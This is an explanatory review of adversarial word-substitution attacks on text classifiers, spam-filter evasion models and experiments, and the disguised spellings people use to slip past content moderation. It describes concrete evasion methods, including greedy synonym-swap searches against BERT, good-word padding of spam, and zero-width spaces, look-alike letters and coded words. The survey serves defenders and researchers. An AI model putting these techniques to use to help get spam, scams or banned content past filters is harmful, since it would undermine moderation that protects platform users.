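# How text classifiers and attack detectors hold up when attackers change few or many words

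## What a word-edit attack is and how its strength is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, and websites use them to find toxic comments. Much of the research uses classifiers that label film or restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Anyone who knows that a classifier screens their messages can reword them to get past it. Researchers have written programs that do this automatically. The programs swap or misspell words, query the classifier and repeat until it gives the wrong answer, sometimes after changing one word and sometimes after changing a third of the text. A defence that works against one of these extremes may fail against the other.

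A classifier computes a probability for every category and outputs the category with the highest one. If a review gets 94% for positive and 6% for negative, the classifier outputs "positive". *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example using these probabilities. The classifier under attack, or victim classifier, labels the original text x correctly because the correct label has the highest probability, P(y|x). The adversarial example x* is a slightly changed version of x for which some other label has the highest probability.

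For an attack to succeed, the correct label must also stay the same. If someone changes "great" to "awful" and the classifier switches to "negative", the classifier is right and the attack has not succeeded. An edited text is valid if it keeps its meaning and its correct label for a human reader, which attack programs can only approximate with automatic checks. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of a successful attack. A classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

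### A greedy attack, step by step

Attackers cannot find such edits by trying every combination, because there are too many. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of W words with T substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 edited versions, or nearly 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 words with ten substitutes each. Attackers usually use a greedy search instead, which changes one word at a time and never revisits a change. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) published in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the victim classifier's output probabilities, not access to its internals.

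1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn, queries the classifier with the shortened text, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The bigger the fall, the more important the word. Function words such as "the" and "when" drop off the list.
2. **Find substitutes.** For the most important word, the program takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a word embedding, a table of numerical vectors in which synonyms lie close together.
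3. **Check the constraints.** A substitute has to be the same part of speech as the original word. The new sentence also has to stay close to the old one according to a separate model that scores similarity of meaning.
4. **Query, then stop or go on.** If any surviving substitute flips the answer, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitute that most reduces the probability of the correct label and returns to step 2 with the next word.

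The stopping rule in step 4 largely determines how many words the attack changes. PWWS (Ren and colleagues) and BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also stop as soon as the classifier's label flips, and the ready-made greedy search in the TextAttack software library runs "until goal is reached or search is exhausted". Published adversarial examples therefore mostly contain as few changes as the search could manage, so a defence tested on them has mostly been tested against attacks that change few words.

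A successful attack may still change more words than it needs to. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that finding the smallest successful edit is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. They wrote a search that keeps several promising versions of the text and looks ahead before choosing the next word. On IMDB film reviews, against a classifier built on Google's language model BERT, TextFooler changed 8.47% of the words on average and their search changed 2.87%. Each average covers only the texts whose classification that method changed (714 of 1,000 for TextFooler and 899 for their search). This makes the comparison a bit loose, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

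A greedy search only adds changes, which is part of the problem. The local search in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) can also restore an original word or swap one substitute for another, and it succeeded more often than the purely greedy version in every comparison.

The rule also doesn't limit how many words an attack changes when the classifier is hard to fool. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that most attacks set no upper limit on the words they may change, and that some end up changing every word in a sentence. The same attack can also change more words against a classifier that is harder to fool. In TextFooler's own results on Yelp reviews, it changed 8.3% of the words to fool an older convolutional network and 13.9% to fool BERT.

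Unlike the other well-known attacks, the original DeepWordBug, published by Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, never checks whether the classifier's answer has flipped. It puts typos into the most important words until it reaches a fixed limit, which was 30 edits in the main experiments. That was 16% of the words in the Enron spam emails, which averaged about 190 words, but it would be nearly three quarters of the words in AG News items of about 41 words. When Morris and colleagues rebuilt DeepWordBug for TextAttack with a search that stops at the first flip, it changed 19.4% of the words in AG News items against a comparable type of network. The attacked models and samples differ, but most of that drop probably comes from the stopping rule.

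According to *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), many attacks that see only the final label, without probabilities, start from a heavily edited text and work back towards the original. They also aim for a light edit, but an attack that runs out of queries early may leave the text heavily edited.

### What the early attacks changed

TextAttack splits every attack into four parts: a goal (here, a wrong label), a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that reject bad ones, and a search method. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from such parts, and many turned out to share most of them. The four attacks named so far all rank words and work down the list, and they differ mainly in the transformation:

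- TextFooler takes substitutes from a word embedding tuned for synonyms.
- BERT-Attack has BERT propose words that fit the surrounding sentence.
- PWWS takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, swaps names for other names of the same type, and orders the words by their importance combined with how much the best substitute would achieve.
- DeepWordBug swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters, so that an important word becomes one the classifier does not know.

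The figures below are self-reported results from 2019 and 2020 against BERT classifiers of that time. The word counts are rough because they are the average rate multiplied by the average text length.

| Texts (average length) | TextFooler: words changed | TextFooler: queries | BERT-Attack: words changed | BERT-Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43 words) | 22.0%, about 9 words | 357 | 15.4%, about 7 words | 213 |
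| Yelp reviews (just over 150) | 13.9%, about 21 words | 827 | 4.1%, about 6 words | 273 |
| IMDB reviews (215) | 6.1%, about 13 words | 1,134 | 4.4%, about 9 words | 454 |
| Fake-news articles (885) | 11.7%, about 104 words | 4,403 | 1.1%, about 10 words | 1,558 |

BERT-Attack changes between 1.1% and 15.4% of the words in a text, but the rate varies mostly because the texts differ in length. The number of words changed stays between roughly six and ten. In 2019 tests on older kinds of neural network, PWWS changed from 3.4% of words on IMDB to 35.1% on questions from Yahoo! Answers.

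These numbers do not carry over well from one set-up to another. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler in their own library against an LSTM, an older type of network that reads word by word, it changed 2.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 5.1% in the original paper. Against BERT, it changed 7.2% in their library and 6.1% in the original paper.

A low rate of changed words can also come from a weak attack that succeeds only on easy texts. With 100 queries per text and no access to probabilities, Liang and colleagues changed 1.0% of the words in Yelp reviews but fooled BERT on only 9.7% of the reviews. The same method changed a similar share of words in Yahoo texts, 1.1%, and fooled Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model without task-specific training, on 93.5% of them.

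### Counting the edits

The perturbation count is the number of words changed in a text, and the perturbation rate is that number divided by the length of the text. For an original text w₁ … w_L and an edited text w₁′ … w_L′, Li, Xu and colleagues write the rate as

ρ = (1/L) · Σ 1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ′],

where the bracket is 1 if word i has changed and 0 if it has not. The sum by itself is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two equally long sequences differ.

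Hamming distance works only for substitutions. If an attacker adds "Honestly," before "the film was dull", every later word moves one place, and a position-by-position comparison finds a difference everywhere. Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, avoids this problem by counting the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. In this example, the edit distance is 1.

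An attack's measured strength also depends on whether one counts words or letters. Gao and colleagues measure edit distance in letters, so turning "heart" into "herat" has an edit distance of 2, since swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits. In words it is a single change.

An edit budget is the maximum count or rate of word edits allowed in an attack. In their comparison of defences, Li, Xu and colleagues allow edits to 30% of the words for AG News (about 13 words) and 10% for IMDB (about 21 words), because IMDB reviews are nearly five times as long. The budget is 40% in TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack and 20% in its version of an earlier genetic attack. No fixed threshold separates light attacks from heavy ones, so these terms mean little without a count or rate.

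### Three things that go by the name of strength

People call an attack strong when it changes many words, when it leaves the classifier with high confidence in the wrong answer, or when the attacker has searched hard. These are separate quantities, and papers do not always state which one "strong" refers to.

Ren and colleagues print several adversarial examples with only one changed word, and the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer varies widely among them. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" turned a film review from positive at 96.7% to negative at 74.8%. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" moved a news item from science to world news at 86.7%. In a third example, replacing "publishing" with "publication" changed the category with only 33.8% confidence, which was enough because there were four categories.

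Researchers usually measure search effort by the number of queries sent to the victim classifier. Many more queries may flip only a few more texts. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews with several search methods, all choosing from the same set of possible edits. A ranked greedy search flipped 17.0% of the reviews with 29 queries on average. Particle swarm optimization, which evolves a population of edited texts, flipped 21.8% with 2,413 queries. Beam search, which keeps the eight best versions at each step, also flipped 21.8%, with 175 queries.

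An attack can also make fewer queries to the classifier yet change more words. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) describes a genetic attack on IMDB reviews that used 212 queries instead of 6,493. It lowered the classifier's accuracy more and changed slightly more words.

The following 20-word review and the numbers after it are invented to show how much the three can differ: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the ending is a delight I will remember for years." Suppose that a classifier calls it positive with 94% confidence and that an attacker has 50 possible substitutes for each word.

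| What the attacker does | Words changed | Confidence in "negative" | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a greedy search, which stops when "superb" becomes "splendid" | 1 (5%) | 54% | 70 |
| Tries every single-word swap and keeps the most damaging, "superb" to "terrific" | 1 (5%) | 97% | 1,000 |
| Applies six swaps that worked on other reviews, without testing them | 6 (30%) | 58% | 0 |
| Runs the greedy search but carries on past the flip, to six words | 6 (30%) | 96% | 320 |

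In the first row, the greedy search uses 20 queries to rank the words and 50 to test substitutes for "superb". It would also have found "terrific", but TextFooler picks the substitute closest in meaning among those that flip the label, regardless of the classifier's confidence. The second and fourth rows are far-boundary examples, which the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. A defence that looks for low-confidence predictions would have a chance at catching the first and third rows but would probably miss these two. One that looks for unusual numbers of odd words would catch the third and fourth rows instead.

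### Hardening the classifier or adding a detector

A defender can change the victim classifier so that edits no longer flip its answer, for instance by training it on adversarial examples. The natural measures of this defense are the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips, and the classifier's accuracy under attack. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 wrong before the attack, which left 157 to attack. DeepWordBug flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier was still right on 29 of the 200, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%. For some classifiers, a defender can also prove that the answer cannot change within a certain number of edits, called the certified radius.

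Alternatively, the defender can leave the classifier unchanged and add an attack detector, a separate check that flags texts that seem to have been edited to fool the classifier. The detector needs different measures because its task is to tell edited texts from unedited ones, not to find the right label. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unedited texts that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. F1 combines precision P with the true positive rate R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

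The table applies one imaginary detector to two streams of text.

| | Half of the texts edited | One text in 100 edited |
|---|---|---|
| Edited texts flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unedited texts flagged | 10 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 90 of 100 = 90% | 90 of 1,080 = 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. F1 is much lower in the second because unedited texts far outnumber edited ones, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on a mail service where nearly all messages are unedited.

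Most detectors produce a score, and the defender picks the threshold above which a text counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarially edited text scores higher than a randomly chosen unedited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two edited texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unedited texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the edited text scores higher in three of the four edited-unedited pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC does not depend on the proportion of texts that are edited. But a detector with a good AUC can still do badly at the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

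All of these measures average over whatever adversarial examples the test contains. Suppose that 70 of the 100 edited texts in the table had 30% of their words changed, and the other 30 had one word changed each. The detector could have reached its 90% true positive rate by catching all 70 of the heavily edited texts and 20 of the lightly edited ones. Its true positive rate against one-word attacks would then be 67%.

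## Why attackers change few or many words, according to cost models and spam-filter experiments

Most of the theory about how much an attacker will change comes from research from the 2000s on spam filters. In this theory, a message that gets past the filter earns the attacker money, and every change to it costs something, such as a few lost customers. The attacker makes the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through, or none if those changes would cost more than the message earns.

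### An attacker who knows the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) analyzes attacks on naive Bayes, the standard type of spam filter at the time. A naive Bayes filter scores each word by the logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if its words' scores add up to more than a threshold. If a word occurs in 1% of spam and 4.5% of legitimate messages, its score is ln(1/4.5), so adding it lowers the total by about 1.5 points. Adding a word that is only 5% more common in legitimate mail lowers the total by about 0.05.

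The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' model knows all the scores. Let G be the number of points by which a message exceeds the threshold, and V the value of getting it through. The attacker finds the lowest-cost set of changes that removes at least G points, and makes them only if they cost less than V. Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test: if every available change removes fewer than G/V points per unit of cost, no set of changes is worth making.

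Suppose a message scores 6 points over a spam filter's threshold. The number of words an attacker needs to add is that gap divided by the average number of points each word lowers the score. An attacker who knows words that lower it by 1.5 points each needs 4. One who guesses, and whose words lower it by 0.05 points on average, needs 120. The message and the filter are the same in both cases, so the thirtyfold difference comes entirely from knowing which words to add.

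An attacker would send the 120-word version only if getting through is worth more than the total cost of adding the words. If getting through is worth 20 times the cost of adding one word, the attacker with good words goes ahead and the guesser gives up. If adding a word costs a tenth as much, getting through is worth adding up to 200 words, so both go ahead. An attacker with poor knowledge therefore makes heavy edits only when the cost per word is low, and otherwise doesn't attack.

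Dalvi and colleagues tested the model with a limit of 20 changed words per message, on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Their ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unedited spam messages. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add words, and 408 when the attacker could only replace words with synonyms. Replacing is harder because the attacker is limited to synonyms of words already in the message, whereas an attacker adding words can choose the best ones from the whole vocabulary.

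### An attacker who has to query the filter

Real spammers rarely know a filter's scores. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replaced the all-knowing attacker with one who can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The attacker starts from an ideal message xᵃ, the version that would sell best if there were no filter, and pays for every departure from it. The price is a linear cost function,

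a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it is not, and aᵢ is the cost of adding or removing that word. Removing the product's name would have a high cost. If every aᵢ is 1, the total is simply the number of words added or removed, so replacing a word counts as two changes.

In this kind of filter, a word is either present or absent, so each good word helps only once and the attacker has to move on to the next best. If features could take any value, the lowest-cost attack would change only the feature that removes the most points per unit of cost.

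Lowd and Meek's search starts from a legitimate message, which differs in many words from the message the attacker ideally wants to send. It undoes these differences one at a time, as long as the filter still lets the message through. Then it tries to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step helps any more, the message has at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. An attacker who runs out of queries partway through is left with many changed words, as with the newer label-only attacks.

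They tried the search on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word scores, but the maximum entropy filter learns them jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The table gives medians.

| Words the attacker could try | Naive Bayes: words changed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words changed | Maximum entropy: queries |
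|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 34 | 25,000 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 31 | 23,000 | 12 | 9,000 |

Trying the long list took more than ten times as many queries, and the attacker needed about ten fewer words against naive Bayes and two fewer against maximum entropy. The hardest messages needed far more changes than the median, with more than 700 to get past naive Bayes using the same attacker and search. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

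### What pushes towards light or heavy edits

An attacker pays for queries once but for added words in every message. Suppose that Q queries produce a word list and the attacker uses it in M messages. If a query costs q, a word costs c and each message needs n words, the cost per message is

c·n + q·Q/M.

Attackers have more reason to test carefully and make light edits in a large campaign, because the test queries matter less when more messages follow. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) gives rough figures. Sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages past the filter, but even 10,000 may be too many to be worthwhile if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

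By querying the filter, an attacker also learns when to stop. Without that feedback, the attacker doesn't know how far the message is from passing and has to add extra words to be safe, which makes blind edits even larger.

When a message is more valuable, the attacker is willing to change more words, but the number needed stays the same. In the example above, the well-informed attacker stops at 4 words even with a budget of 200. Value matters for messages far above the threshold, which need heavy edits that are worthwhile only when the payoff is high. With bulk mail, a single message is worth very little. *Enforcing Bulk Mail Classification* points out that a marketer can send billions of emails at negligible cost and needs only a handful of sales to make a profit. But adding words by program also costs almost nothing, so heavy edits can still be profitable.

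The last factor is the human reader, who must still want to buy after reading the edited message. Suppose each replaced word puts off 5% of the remaining customers. After 4 replacements, 81% are left, and after 120, only 0.2%. If the attacker instead adds 120 words below the sales pitch and each puts off only 0.1%, 89% are left. Human readers therefore give the attacker a strong reason to edit lightly when replacing words, but only a weak one when adding them below the pitch.

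### Adding words to spam

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) added between 10 and 400 random words to one very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. They drew the words either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words, after removing those typical of spam. The first filter they tested, SpamBayes, classifies messages as "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure".

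| Words added | Dictionary words: legitimate | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: legitimate | Common words: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 |

Adding 100 common words got most versions of the message through the filter, while adding even 400 dictionary words got fewer through. Including the original message in SpamBayes's training data helped only a little. Of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words, 735 still passed, as did all the versions with 200.

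The second filter, CRM114, caught every version. Adding common words raised its median spam score, possibly because it had learned some of the resulting word sequences as signs of spam. Results from a single base message are weak evidence about either filter in general, but they show that changing more words does not always help an attacker.

Lowd and Meek used far more mail in their good-word experiments, and compared guessing words blindly with choosing them by testing. They set both of their Hotmail filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

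The blind attackers picked words that are common in English, or common in English but rare in spam. The attackers who could query the filter first mixed a spam message with a legitimate one until they had two versions that differed by one word, only one of which the filter blocked. They then added candidate words to the blocked version, one at a time, and counted a word as good if it got the message past the filter. The simpler attack kept the first good words it found, and the more thorough one compared good words and kept the best.

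| How the attacker chose words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent in English | 898 to 1,920 (0) | 845 to 2,110 (0) |
| Frequent in English, rare in spam | 112 to 257 (0) | 149 to 735 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The blind rows show ranges because the blind attacks used four different sources of English text. For words that are frequent in English but rare in spam, Reuters news articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, which a blind attacker cannot know. Queries have steeply diminishing returns. Against naive Bayes, the first 3,000 or so reduce the number of words needed by 53 compared with the best blind attack, and the next 59,000 reduce it by another 30, so many attackers would sensibly stop somewhere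 between those points.

Random dictionary words did not work at all here and, on average, made a message look more like spam. This seems to contradict Wittel and Wu's results with SpamBayes, but the filters had learned from different mail. Spammers had been padding their messages with random words for some time, and a filter trained on enough of those messages will treat such words as a sign of spam.

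The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but attacks that changed few words beat it more easily. This is because it relies heavily on a small number of words. An attacker's single best word supplied 63% of the points needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a penalty that kept the weights smaller, the attacks still worked, but each needed 60% to 100% more words.

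### Replacing words and adding nonsense

A block of unrelated words at the end of an email is itself a clue that the email is spam. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), therefore replaced words instead of adding them. They trained the open-source filter SpamAssassin on about 30,000 emails and used it to find the words most typical of spam. Their program then replaced each of these words in 100 spam messages with the synonym least typical of spam, and they sent the results through three filters.

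| Words the program tried to replace | Average attempts per message | Past SpamAssassin | Past DSPAM | Past Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Spam probability above 80% | 19 | 30 | 46 | 22 |
| Spam probability above 60% | 36 | 31 | 53 | 23 |

The program found no synonym for about a quarter of the words it tried to replace. Increasing the attempted replacements from 19 to 36 got 7 more messages past DSPAM and one more past each of the other filters. Most of the gain came from replacing the words most typical of spam. Replacing milder words added little and damaged the text. In one diet advertisement, for example, "weight loss results" became "weight passing results".

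SpamAssassin held up better than DSPAM because it relies on more than words. A score of 5 points was enough to block a message, and a link to a known spam site could add more than 10, which no amount of rewording could offset.

The filters described so far mostly treat a message as a collection of separate words. Burago and Lowd, in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (2015), attacked a filter that predicts each character from the three before it, so the effect of a word depends on where it appears. Their attacker uses a sample of mail similar to the filter's training data to learn which character sequences are more common in additions that get spam through than in additions that fail. A program then generates such sequences at the end of the message until the filter accepts it.

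In a collection of 6,046 emails, the median spam message had to grow by 8% to get past the filter, and the average was 11%. When the added text was generated only to resemble legitimate mail, the median was 70% and the average 99%. For a 200-word message, the medians are about 16 and 140 extra words. Both methods stopped at the first success, so the difference comes from knowing what to add. The added text was mostly gibberish, which doesn't matter to a spammer as long as readers ignore the end of the email.

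### What the models assume away

Counting every changed word equally is convenient but wrong, because it treats replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" the same as deleting the product's name and adding an unrelated word. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) models attackers who swap synonyms or change a few letters, and its cost function assigns zero cost to these changes. An attacker with a fixed budget can then change many more words.

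Li and Vorobeychik's later paper, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), also questions whether attackers stop as soon as they succeed. One of its two attackers does, as in the earlier models. The other minimises the filter's spam score plus the cost of the edits, and so benefits from looking more harmless even after getting past the filter. In the example with the 6-point gap, suppose that adding a word costs this attacker as much as a one-point drop in the score is worth. The attacker then keeps adding 1.5-point words after the fourth, and stops only when the remaining words are worth less than a point each. This attacker edits more heavily than the first and causes the filter to make a more confident mistake, even though both have the same knowledge.

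The other big assumption is that the filter stays the same, and Lowd and Meek tested what happens when it is retrained. Their attackers added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000, which cut blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on messages edited in this way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This result probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the attackers kept using the old list, and Lowd and Meek used test results to set the weight of the new examples.

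A filter can also anticipate the attack. For each incoming message, Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter works out which spam messages an attacker would have changed into that message, and includes their probability when judging whether it is spam. When the attacker added words, the improved filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages, while the original filter missed all of them. When the attacker used synonyms, the improved filter missed 164 and the original missed 408. In these tests, the attacker did not know that the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither reached a stable strategy. Spammers converged on the same good words, the filter learned to distrust those words, the spammers stopped using them, and the words became good again.

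Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, look for a point at which both spammer and filter designer would stop adapting. In their game, the attacker first chooses how to transform the spam, and the defender then adjusts the filter. Heavier changes get more messages past the filter, but each message earns less. At the extreme, a spammer could send a genuine journal call for papers, which would pass the filter but sell nothing. Both sides stop adapting when further edits would reduce the attacker's profit and a stricter filter would block too much legitimate mail.

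In Li and Vorobeychik's model, the defender instead moves first, choosing a filter knowing that attackers will respond to it. Their exact solution handles only dozens of features. Their practical alternative handles thousands. It trains a filter, generates attacks on it, adds these to the training data and repeats until it finds no new attacks, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. However, the basic guarantee holds only if the simulated attacker finds the best possible edits, so it doesn't cover a real attacker who finds better ones.

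All of these models assume an attacker who calculates. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to edit spam by hand until it got past a naive Bayes filter. Each person had 20 tries per task and earned more if the successful version was closer to the original. They still added or deleted about 48 words between tries, on average, and when the filter's answers were accurate, it blocked 77% of the tries. This fits the prediction that people with few queries edit heavily, although the score counted only the 500 words that the filter used, so many changes did not reduce their pay. Fewer than 3% of the edits were synonyms, the main tool of most automated attacks, while more than 45% changed letters within words. Crowd workers only stand in for spammers, and edits collected from social platforms are better evidence of what people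 do when they have their own reasons to get past a filter.

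## What people change on real platforms, and whether edits must be hidden

Several research teams have collected text that people disguised to get past moderation. These collections are good evidence of which kinds of edits people make, but poor evidence of how many words they change, because the main studies do not report that number for each message.

### Misspelled words on social platforms

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) studied "engagement bait" on Facebook, posts that beg for likes and shares. Facebook demotes such posts when it detects them, so some posters disguise the wording. The researchers compiled ten kinds of edits from disguised public posts and earlier research.

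| Edit | What "Please like and share" turns into |
|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring letters | Plaese like adn sahre |
| Hit a neighbouring key | Plwase lime and sharr |
| Repeat or drop vowels | Pls likee nd sharee |
| Add stray punctuation | Pleas.e lik,e and shar!e |
| Add stray spaces | Pl ease lik e and sha re |
| Put spaces between all the letters of a word | Please l i k e and s h a r e |
| Put another character between all the letters of a word | P.l.e.a.s.e like and share |
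| Put invisible zero-width spaces between letters | (looks unchanged) |
| Use look-alike letters | Pleãse lîke and sharê |
| Build letters out of several symbols | PLE/\SE LIKE /\ND SH/\RE |

They give no frequencies, but they note that wrong keys, swapped letters and changed vowels are more common than stray spaces. Ordinary typos probably explain part of the difference.

The researchers also do not count the edited words in each post. In their own test, they edited every word of more than two letters, so all four words of "Please like and share" would change. They chose this level of editing, which is about as heavy as an attack can get, without measuring how much the posts were edited. It cut the AUC of a BERT classifier from 0.71 to 0.61. Much of this damage is easy to undo. One rule deletes any character that alternates with the letters of a word, and another turns look-alike characters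 back into plain letters. For a simpler classifier, the two rules raised the AUC under attack from 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.79 on unedited posts.

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected misspellings on a much larger scale, extracting more than 600,000 from 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts, news comments and search queries. Its program groups words by sound using an improved version of Soundex, a code that keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining letters into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. The improved version also treats look-alike symbols as letters. Two spellings count as variants of one word if they share a code and are only a few letter edits apart.

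People repeat letters ("diiirty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), spell by sound ("republikan") and capitalise an insult inside a word ("democRATs"). Repeated letters seem to be especially common. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) used the same program to build the test set in *NoisyHate*, and it favoured repeated letters so strongly that they had to give the rarer types extra weight. The spellings in the test set came from real people, but the researchers inserted exactly one into each comment, so it can't be used to tell how many words people change.

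Many of these misspellings may never have fooled a classifier. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) points out that a human-written perturbation, unlike an adversarial example, need not change any classifier's output. For example, someone who writes "democRATs" may only be making a joke.

Attack programs misspell words differently from people. Le and colleagues generated every misspelling that several programs could make of some offensive words, then looked for them in real comments. One of the programs was TextBugger, which mixes typos with synonym swaps. At least 50 Reddit commenters had used 51.6% of its misspellings of five common swear words. For a list of over 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of its misspellings appeared in 34 million news comments. The figures for DeepWordBug were 0% and 0.27%. These percentages somewhat understate the coverage of programs that generate many variants, since 7.1% of TextBugger's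 list is still about 11,000 spellings that real people used. But testing a defence against DeepWordBug clearly exposes it to few human misspellings.

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google, on 200 toxic comments. They report its precision, which here presumably means the share of comments it caught, since all of them were toxic. Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they replaced a random 25% of the words with human misspellings, and to 0.82 at 50%. It fell to 0.12 when a search program chose which words to misspell and how, drawing on both human and TextBugger spellings.

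### Coded words, scam texts and phishing

Some people replace the whole word instead of misspelling it. "Algospeak" is wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", both cited in *Stronger Together* (2025). Once enough readers know the code, changing a single word can be enough to avoid moderation and still be understood. Users can also move the message into images, which a text classifier cannot process. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes posters who write "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", a banned term for content that glorifies thinness, and others who use pictures of deer and fawns to romanticise frailty.

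A common trick in Chinese is to replace a character with one that sounds similar. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, gathered 500 comments with such replacements from the social platform RedNote. They looked for comments that fitted their four categories and dropped those that made no sense without context. The replacement was another Chinese character in 352 comments, Latin letters in 87, digits in 32 and a mix of these in 29. One comment means "This building is sheltered from the wind" as written, but read aloud it sounds like the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". They kept equal numbers of offensive and harmless comments. The harmless ones mostly came from wordplay or typing errors, so a detector that flagged every odd spelling would raise many false alarms.

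The best language model in their test, OpenAI's o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments, though newer models are probably better at this. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,000 real text messages from the network of the operator China Unicom. Fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless messages each made up about a quarter, and most of the messages in the first three groups contained disguised wording. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 94.1% of the risky messages, but it is too slow and expensive to read every text on a phone network. A much smaller model caught 79.2% with ordinary training and 89.5% when it was first taught to find and undo the disguises.

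Huang and colleagues list disguises including sound-alike and look-alike characters, inserted spaces and symbols, split web addresses, slang, and padding at the start or end. To check the model's restorations, they marked every disguised stretch by hand in 200 of the messages. The average number of marks per message would be close to the missing count of changes per message.

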